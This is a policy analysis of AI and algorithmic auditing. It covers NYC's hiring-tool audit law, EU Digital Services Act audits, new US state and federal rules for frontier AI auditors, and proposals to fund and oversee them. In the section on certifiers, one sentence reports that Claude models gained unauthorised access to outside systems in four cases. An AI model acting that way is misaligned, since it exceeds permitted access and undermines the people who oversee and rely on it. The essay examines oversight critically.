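The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same product and have different obligations. An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and an interview 35% needs an audit, but probably wouldn't need one if it reversed those weights. Outsiders can't see which weights an employer uses.

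For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The employers were randomly sampled, mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the figures may not apply to other kinds of work.

The study's title refers to how hard these numbers are to interpret. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, or it may not use such a tool, or it may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York.

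Employers also have a reason to hide an unfavourable audit. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation, while a published ratio of 0.70 could help someone win a much larger discrimination claim. Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

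Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. If they are right, employers have mainly published their better results, and the public record has the same flaw as a credit rating market in which issuers can suppress bad ratings. The tools in the sample may also have been unusually fair. A confidential register of every completed audit would settle this by letting researchers compare the published results with the rest.

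The legal risk of publishing may have changed since then. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone. But in December New York State explicitly added such claims to its human rights law, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. State courts had already been accepting them, so the amendment may do more to encourage lawsuits than to change the law.

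### What employers published

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, after hundreds of hours of searching. Eleven firms had carried out the audits, and three of these firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports.

In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier count than it appears to, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be included in the 53%. Some employers do publish unflattering results, so concealment cannot be the only explanation.

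The reports also show that a fixed formula can leave auditors much discretion. An auditor who considers an employer's own data insufficient may use data from other employers or invented "test data", for which DCWP has set no requirements. About one report in six used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate, so neither test showed how the tool treats real people.

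More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most-selected group, as the rules require. Auditors chose the comparison group in different ways. Some employers reported identical results, apparently because they had pooled data on the same tool, and readers could not tell how much of the data came from each employer.

Employers and vendors sometimes claimed far more than the audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but anyone can check the study's public data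 and code.

### How auditors worked

Published reports reveal little about what happens between an auditor and a client. Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts on the New York law for *Auditing Work*.

The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on how to fix problems and some certified that an audit had been done properly. Many had audited companies they already worked with. One said that working closely with clients on their data had allowed a better audit. Others thought that an independent auditor must never give advice, and two noted that American law forbids financial auditors from selling many other services to their clients. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the "independent" auditor, which the rules clearly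 prohibit.

Several firms also sold broader advice on responsible AI, and two interviewees said this work was more lucrative than audits. An auditor that sells both has more to lose if the client leaves, but the interviews do not show whether anyone softened an audit to protect consulting income.

Clients' reactions were another source of pressure. One interviewee compared them to the stages of grief, with clients first insisting that they must have supplied the wrong data, then despairing, and finally accepting the result. Some clients supplied little data at first and gave full access only after early results pointed to a problem.

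Getting data was often the hardest part of an audit. The law places duties on the employer, but the vendor usually holds the records and has no duty to provide them. Some vendors cited trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements as reasons not to share them. Where clients had not recorded race or sex, some auditors guessed it from people's names, although the rules forbid this. One client without any data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women because half of the population is.

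The auditors also had to choose which records to test. DCWP allows an audit to cover only certain periods or regions, but the summary must explain the data and should preferably give the reason for the limit. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) likewise found that the rules leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

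Some auditors filled these gaps with their own criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adapts financial auditing methods and derives criteria for the New York audits. But each audit firm can write its own criteria, and an employer can compare them before choosing a firm.

Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and did not reach every firm with a published audit, so those who agreed to talk may have been more confident in their work than the rest. Their accounts are good evidence of the choices auditors faced, but not of how common each abuse was.

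*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), an earlier study of the wider field, found similar uncertainty. Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in auditing algorithms and interviewed ten industry leaders. One interviewee said AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". The study recommended that auditors disclose the main parts of their findings for peer review and that auditors themselves be formally evaluated. The researchers compiled the survey list themselves, so the answers may overrepresent auditors who were already visible.

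Daniel Schiff, Stephanie Kelley and Javier Camacho Ibáñez later interviewed 34 people in seven countries who worked on ethics audits of AI for private companies. The auditors had few staff, poor data and little guidance on what regulations meant. They concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, which are relatively easy to treat as technical problems, and seldom reported to outsiders. This focus narrowed the criteria without any client demanding a favourable result. Like Groves and colleagues, the researchers relied on auditors' descriptions of their own work, which would miss any bias the auditors had not noticed.

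### The state checks the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The lost calls mattered because the department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and rejected applicants seldom know that software screened them.

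DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that some of these concerned the auditor's independence. Timko and Schmidt wrote the article for DCI, which sells Local Law 144 audits and benefits when employers worry about enforcement.

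The comparison resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, except that it tested the regulator instead of the auditors. The Comptroller called the 17 violations potential, so the true number may be lower. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. Neither review could therefore show how many employers had avoided an audit altogether, and the public knows least about those employers.

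The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to review audits more carefully and consult its technology office, but it refused to search proactively for employers that might be breaking the law. It also declined to investigate all 17 potential violations.

New York City has been slow to adopt new rules. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithms and automated hiring tools affect employees but doesn't change the audit requirement. In May, Hoodline (2026) reported that seven council members had sponsored a bill to create an AI watchdog for the city.

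### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has stricter rules for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met all its duties under the relevant part of the Act, from handling complaints to reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or children. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises.

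The Act's independence conditions are more detailed than New York's. An audit firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

These conditions address self-review, familiarity and the most blatant form of self-interest, but each has limits. A firm may still sell the platform unrelated services. The first audits appeared in 2024, so the ten-year limit will not force any platform to change its auditor until the 2030s. The rule on fees, like Apollo's similar policy, does not stop the platform from hiring a different auditor the following year.

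The accounting firm EY carried out many of the first audits. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists EY as the auditor of Facebook, YouTube, four other Google services, Apple's App Store, Pinterest and Snapchat. EY also audited Instagram, while its competitor KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, one of the three firms that dominated the New York reports.

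EY was already the financial auditor of Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet, Apple, Pinterest and Snap. Article 37 permits a company's financial auditor to do its DSA audit too, because a financial audit is not a "non-audit service". EY therefore had more to lose than the DSA contract if it angered one of these clients. However, American rules already restricted the consulting that EY could sell to these companies, and inspectors checked its financial audits. One could test whether these ties matter by comparing how often EY and firms without them found breaches of the same duties at similar platforms.

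*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) anticipated this prominence of traditional audit firms and warned that their standardised procedures could crowd out more ambitious ways of examining algorithms. The first audit reports offer some support for this warning. *Beyond the Checkbox* examined how auditors had checked duties concerning recommendation systems and targeted advertising, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. It recommended tests with automated accounts that imitate users. Unlike a document review, which can only establish what a platform intended, such a test could show what the platform recommends to a 14-year-old.

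### Who decides what "timely" means

Article 37 requires each report to give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out, or explain why it will not. Platforms publish the results, though they may remove confidential information.

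The auditor also reaches a separate conclusion on each duty, and a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. The overall opinion is therefore a poor basis for comparing platforms, because a platform that failed to label a few advertisements correctly could receive the same negative opinion as one that ignored threats to children. The useful information is in the individual conclusions, which depend on how the auditor interpreted each duty.

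The duties are often vague. Platforms must deal with reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner, for example, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks. An accountant normally compares a company's records with a detailed standard, but most of these duties had no equivalent standard when the first audits took place.

The European Commission's detailed rules specify the audit process more closely than the audit criteria. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), the draft rules required auditors to consider three kinds of risk, borrowed from financial auditing. Inherent risk is the chance that a service of this kind will break a rule. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks will fail to prevent or catch the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor will miss it. These categories help an auditor decide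 where to look hardest, but they don't set criteria such as how many days a "timely" response may take.

Before the audit, the platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can criticise them, for example by adding comments to a positive conclusion if a benchmark seems unsuitable. But the auditor still starts from the platform's interpretation of compliance, just as METR applied OpenAI's threshold for dangerous capabilities.

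Suppose a platform's benchmark is to answer 95% of reports within three days, and it answers 96% in that time but only 70% within one day. The platform passes by its own benchmark, but an auditor who thinks reports of violent threats need an answer within one day would fail it on the same records. The auditor can reject the platform's benchmark but must then defend a stricter one that no regulator has endorsed.

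Platforms can also influence part of the audit's scope. Auditors check the commitments that platforms make under voluntary codes of conduct, so a platform can reduce what is audited by committing to less. In January 2025, shortly before the EU turned its voluntary code on disinformation into one of these audited codes, Google told the Commission that it would not commit to adding fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos.

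### What regulators found

The Commission supervises the largest platforms directly and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data, and that Facebook and Instagram had made it needlessly hard to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. In December, it fined X €120 million for using misleading blue check marks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and that the company had not done enough to reduce the harm.

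None of this proves that the auditors failed, because they examined earlier periods, the Commission has far greater powers to investigate, and companies can still contest preliminary findings. An auditor may also have reported the same fault first, but in X's case that would be weak evidence of independence, because the Commission had published its preliminary findings in July 2024, a few months before the first audit reports appeared. Auditors would show their value most clearly by reporting serious breaches that the Commission had not yet noticed.

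The decision on TikTok's design is the most relevant to who sets the criteria. An auditor can check how long a platform takes to answer complaints, but somebody has to decide when an endless stream of videos becomes a systemic risk. If an auditor had accepted TikTok's measures as reasonable and the Commission had then called them inadequate, they could have agreed on the facts and disagreed only about the standard. As the Commission decides more cases, auditors will be able to use its interpretations, which should leave platforms less room to supply their own.

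### A narrow formula and broad duties

| | New York's Local Law 144 | Article 37 of the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether an audit is necessary | The employer, by judging how much it relies on the tool | The Commission, by designating platforms |
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer or the tool's vendor | The platform |
| Limits on other work and long relationships | No involvement with the tool; no set limit on years of service | No related services for 12 months before or after; ten years at most |
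| Criteria | One formula with no pass mark | Many duties, often interpreted through the platform's benchmarks |
| Access to data | No duty on vendors to provide it | A duty on the platform to provide data and access to premises |
| After a bad result | Publication, but no duty to change the tool | A plan to correct the problem, or reasons for refusing |

Employers in New York have little control over the formula, but they can influence whether the law applies, which data the auditor uses and, in practice, whether anyone sees the result. In Europe, the Commission decides which platforms need an audit, so a platform that wants a better result has more reason to focus on how the auditor interprets the platform's duties. Stricter rules on auditors' financial ties would not have fixed either weakness.

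A precise formula makes an audit easier to check. Gerchick and colleagues could identify impossible ratios from the published tables alone, and the Comptroller's staff could re-examine the city's work company by company. New York's main failure was that few officials did such checking. Someone who wanted to repeat a DSA audit would need the platform's internal records and would first have to decide what "timely" or "reasonable" meant. The Commission has the authority to obtain the records and decide what the words mean, so the quality of these audits will probably depend on how often it compares its own conclusions with the auditors'.

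## Independence rules and funding schemes for AI auditors

New York's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act leave companies to choose and pay their auditors, and most newer rules for AI do the same. The rules differ more in who sets the criteria and who, if anyone, checks the auditor's work. Schemes that would take the choice or the payment away from the company are still proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the criteria | Who checks the auditor |
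|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006, for firms that certify how companies manage AI | The company | The company | An international standard, with controls the company selects | An accreditation body |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The provider, in the few cases that need an outside body | The provider | The Act and European technical standards | A national authority |
| EU code for general-purpose models (voluntary) | The developer | Left open | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | Nobody directly |
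| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer | The developer | Mostly the developer, in its own safety framework | State officials receive the full report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (audits optional) | The company | The company | The auditor proposes methods and the state approves the auditor | A state agency |
| FRONTIER Act (a federal bill) | The developer, among licensed auditors | The developer | A broad standard in the bill, with methods left to the auditor | The federal government |
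| White House accord (voluntary) | The company | Presumably the company | The companies | Nobody |
| Compulsory insurance (proposal) | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | Insurance regulators, and the insurer's own losses |
| Pooled fund (proposal) | The fund | Developers, through the fund | The fund, which approves methods | The fund and accreditation bodies |
| Overseer modelled on the PCAOB (proposal) | Usually still the company | Usually still the company | The overseer, with government approval | The overseer |

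### Certifiers and notified bodies

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and keeping records. A company that wants to show it follows the standard hires a certification body. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, requires those bodies, among other things, to use auditors who understand AI and to allow enough time for each audit.

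It builds on a general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which describes the client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality. A certifier may not advise clients on the management systems it certifies, and someone who has advised a client must normally wait two years before auditing it. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check the certifiers and sometimes watch them at work.

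These rules deal fairly well with self-review, but the certificate covers little of what worries people about frontier AI. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025 and has since reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The certifier may not have made a mistake, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a sound procedure for testing models without testing any models. Michael Power described hospital audits similarly.

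The EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies, organisations that a member state has approved to check products before they go on sale. A notified body may not design, sell or advise on high-risk AI systems, and it must be independent of both the provider and the provider's competitors. Most other rules don't cover ties to competitors, which matter in frontier AI because an evaluator who owned shares in one developer could profit from a harsh report on another.

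Few AI systems will need a notified body. The Act treats hiring, credit scoring and exam marking as high-risk uses, but lets providers assess their own systems. The main exception is biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, whose providers need an outside check if they haven't fully applied approved European standards. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows that product's own procedure, which may already involve a notified body. New York City requires employers to get an outside audit of their hiring software every year, whereas in the EU the software's provider will assess it alone.

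Most of the high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

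For the most capable models, the code requires evaluations by qualified independent outsiders as well as the developer's own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

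Both exceptions are reasonable in a field with so few specialists, but a developer could exploit them. The developer first judges whether two models are similar enough for the first exception. It also sets the terms it offers evaluators, and if it offered only four days and strict secrecy, it might well find nobody willing. It could then benefit from the second exception by offering poor terms, unless the EU's AI Office asked what it had offered. The office can insist on an answer because it has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

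The developer also defines the levels of risk it will accept and must justify them to the AI Office. An outside evaluator under the code can therefore choose its tests but not the threshold, much like METR with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Professional codes and credentials

AI auditors have no licence that can be revoked, but they have begun to acquire credentials. In 2025 ISACA, an association of IT auditors, introduced an AI auditing qualification for people who already hold certain audit qualifications. ISACA's code of ethics requires holders to be objective.

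Expulsion from a professional body could deter some deliberate misreporting, but nobody needs ISACA's credential to evaluate a frontier model, and many of the best evaluators are machine learning researchers who wouldn't consider applying for it. An exam can test whether someone understands conflicts of interest, but passing it doesn't remove the conflicts they have.

### Which American laws require an audit

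An Illinois law requires audits of frontier AI developers, although press accounts disagree about whether any American law does. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the official summary of the bill that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, lists annual independent third-party audits as mandatory. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the duty begins on 1 January 2028. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

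The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own safety framework. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full report, and the public gets a redacted summary, so a developer can't hide a bad audit, as some employers apparently did in New York City. But a vague framework is easier to satisfy than a precise one, so the law gives developers a reason to commit to less in their frameworks.

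The technology industry group TechNet complained that Illinois would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law. TechNet has a point, but developers could remove much of the subjectivity by writing frameworks with measurable commitments. The state could also prescribe some minimum contents for these frameworks in enough detail for an auditor to check.

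New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, does not appear to require an audit, although WTOP News also reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for its law to apply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the Illinois law with the amended RAISE Act and lists a mandatory audit among the features that Illinois added. Another law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, calls the Illinois audit requirement the first for large frontier developers. The amended RAISE Act largely copies California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

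SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists its six main duties, which include publishing a safety framework, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers, but not hiring an auditor. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it can comply with very little outside testing if it describes that testing honestly.

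### California's 2026 laws on auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets them accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. They must also be free of the company's control and not depend on it operationally. Apollo Research has almost the same policy on fees.

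An auditor that applies for this status proposes its own benchmarks, measures and methods, and the state's Government Operations Agency decides whether it qualifies. If the agency approved two auditors with very different methods, a company could choose the one whose audit is easier to pass. The agency must also consult working groups on standards. These groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies may stop each other from adding a rule that suits only one of them, but they share an interest in rules that are cheap to meet.

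Under the statute, no company has to undergo an audit to operate in California. But an audit is relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, which gives companies a reason to buy a favourable one. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise.

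The companion law, AB 1405, prohibits anyone from selling a "covered" AI audit in California without registering, starting 1 January 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible for the audited matters at the company. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

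Legislators also weakened a rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can do either as soon as their part in it ends.

The registry may also leave out the evaluators who matter most for frontier AI. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, which probably excludes a voluntary test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

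At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called registration premature because nobody had agreed on standards for judging auditors. A register could make a poor auditor look officially approved. The best reply is that standards take years to develop, and meanwhile the register gives people somewhere to report misconduct and lets the state remove auditors for it. The state could also publish how many complaints it receives and how it handles them, so that people don't mistake registration for a quality mark.

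SB 813 gave the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria for verification organisations. Governor Gavin Newsom soon issued an executive order that moved this deadline to 1 May 2027 and set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for key work on the auditor registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. On 18 November he released recommendations that would make independent testing compulsory throughout training and deployment and have the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law.

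A California law signed in September, SB 1119, requires independent child safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The law may have added to the confusion about frontier models.

### The federal bill and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act would set a national requirement for the largest AI developers to retain licensed auditors, who would report to federal officials. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its sponsors introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors. OpenAI has endorsed the audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress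 passes it first.

The White House accord of 29 September asks each company for four layers of control: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee only has to receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes problems. Unlike an audit committee under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, it does not have to hire, pay or supervise the auditor.

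National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test. The companies will meet to write standards themselves. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. They also quote a line in the accord that allows for its steps to become law later.

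The accord was nevertheless a change of position. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had distrusted the leading evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, and that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". If the government licensed auditors, officials with such views would have some power over who may do the work. That could correct a narrow outlook among evaluators or exclude people for their opinions.

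### When Britain's institute lost early access

Government evaluators depend on developers for access to models, though not for fees. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told Parliament that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access.

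Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he said the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

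The American government cited security, and nothing suggests that it objected to AISI's findings. Still, a foreign government's request to two companies had interrupted the work of the world's best-funded public evaluator. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

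In the retention inequality, V for AISI is the value of continued access, which the US government as well as the developers can now withdraw. British ministers also want their country to lead on AI testing, so they have their own reasons to avoid a quarrel. This does not prove that AISI's reports have become milder, but a decline in its published criticism of American models after October, without a similar decline from other evaluators, would suggest that they had.

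### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised on California's November recommendations, developed the idea of "regulatory markets". Under this scheme, a government decides what outcome it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find good methods. The government can withdraw the licence of any regulator that fails.

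Fathom has turned a related proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball into model legislation. Supporters argue that officials know less about AI systems than the companies do, and that rules written into law go out of date quickly. Fathom (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, without specifying a testing method in statute. Connecticut has begun a pilot in which the state may approve up to five such organisations.

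The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Chile's vehicle inspectors became more lenient once drivers could choose between two companies, so having even five AI verifiers could be enough to make them lenient too.

Fathom answers that a verifier will lose its licence if its work proves unreliable. Most AI evaluators today face no penalty this serious. The threat should work best against frequent harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, because officials would soon see which verifiers had approved the worst systems. It would work poorly against rare catastrophes, because a lenient verifier might keep its licence for ten years and lose it only after a catastrophe had happened.

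The government could keep licensing verifiers but assign them to developers, rather than letting developers choose. Verifiers could still compete for a larger share of the assignments, based on how well their findings held up when a second team checked them. The Gujarat trial, which combined assigned auditors with repeat measurements and a bonus for accuracy, is the best evidence that such a scheme can work.

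### Insurers as the paying party

Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's system of technical inspection to a steam boiler explosion that killed a person at a brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association had to pay when a boiler failed, so it had a good reason to find faults before that happened.

The Institute for Law & AI wants to apply this logic to AI by requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that may have to pay for an accident would choose the assessor, or employ its own, and charge a higher premium for a riskier model. The insurer would then lose money on a flattering assessment rather than gain a client from it.

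But insurers care about the losses they would have to pay, which may be a small part of the harm. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, and each year there is a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that costs society $100 billion. The expected cost is $100 million a year for society but only $1 million for the insurer. An inspection that halved the risk would be worth $50 million to society and $0.5 million to the insurer, so the insurer would refuse to spend $2 million on it. Its assessors and their criteria would therefore focus on smaller, more common losses.

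Insurers also sell to the companies they assess. They collect premiums every year, but a catastrophe may never happen, so a manager could win business by asking few questions and retire before any claim is made. Rating agencies had a similar incentive during the boom before 2008. Some insurers may not want to cover AI risks at all. Koivula and Tlaie, who favour insurance incentives, concede that these risks are harder to insure than car accidents because one failure could hurt people everywhere at once. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies.

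Supporters can reply that governments could require more cover than one insurer can bear. American nuclear operators buy private insurance and are jointly liable for a much larger second layer, so each has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. AI developers could share such a layer too, but it would still have an upper limit, and someone else would have to manage the risks above it. The proposal is much stronger for ordinary harms, where the insurer pays for most of the damage.

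### A pooled assessment fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company in 2025. If five companies paid $30 million each, the fund would have $150 million, about twice what METR secured in six months of 2026.

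Under Koivula and Tlaie's proposal, an independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set minimum qualifications, approve evaluation methods and move assessors to another company after a set period. The proposal also includes a protected way for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

The fund would stop developers from threatening to hire a different assessor next year, but every assessor would then depend on one buyer. If the fund's managers disliked alarming reports, or preferred researchers from their own circle, a critical assessor would have no other buyer. Developers could also influence the managers as long as contributions to the fund were voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want the first money to come from the Frontier Model Forum, which is the developers' own association.

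A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would address the second worry. The worry about a single buyer is harder to remove, but the fund could reduce it by publishing its reasons for each appointment, drawing lots among qualified assessors, and keeping a fixed share of its money for second opinions from teams it hadn't previously used. Funding alone wouldn't stop a developer from withholding a model or limiting access to four days, so the fund would also need a right of access.

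### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit, modelled on the PCAOB, that would write standards for frontier AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The government would have final approval of the standards. Until such a body exists, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good the audits are.

PCAOB inspections seem to have improved audits even where clients still paid the auditors, but an inspector of AI evaluators would have no comparable standard to apply. It could already repeat a sample of tests, compare an evaluator's published conclusions with its working papers, and find out whether the developer had asked for changes. It could also count the assessments that began but never led to a report, which would fill the largest gap in the public record. None of this requires agreement on how to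 measure dangerous capabilities. Standards could then develop from the disputes inspectors encountered.

The overseer would need staff who understand frontier models, and would have to hire them from much the same places as evaluators do. The proposal has the same problem because its listed contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, the testing firm UL Solutions, an AI insurance company and AVERI, where Brundage works. Most of these organisations could gain work from compulsory audits. The proposal could still be right, and auditors know where audits fail, but someone else should decide how often developers have to buy them.

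### AI Assurance Levels

Even an independent auditor may see very little of what it audits. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit can support.

At level 1, the best that current practice achieves, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and draws conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole. The auditor takes less for granted at higher levels, and at level 4 could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

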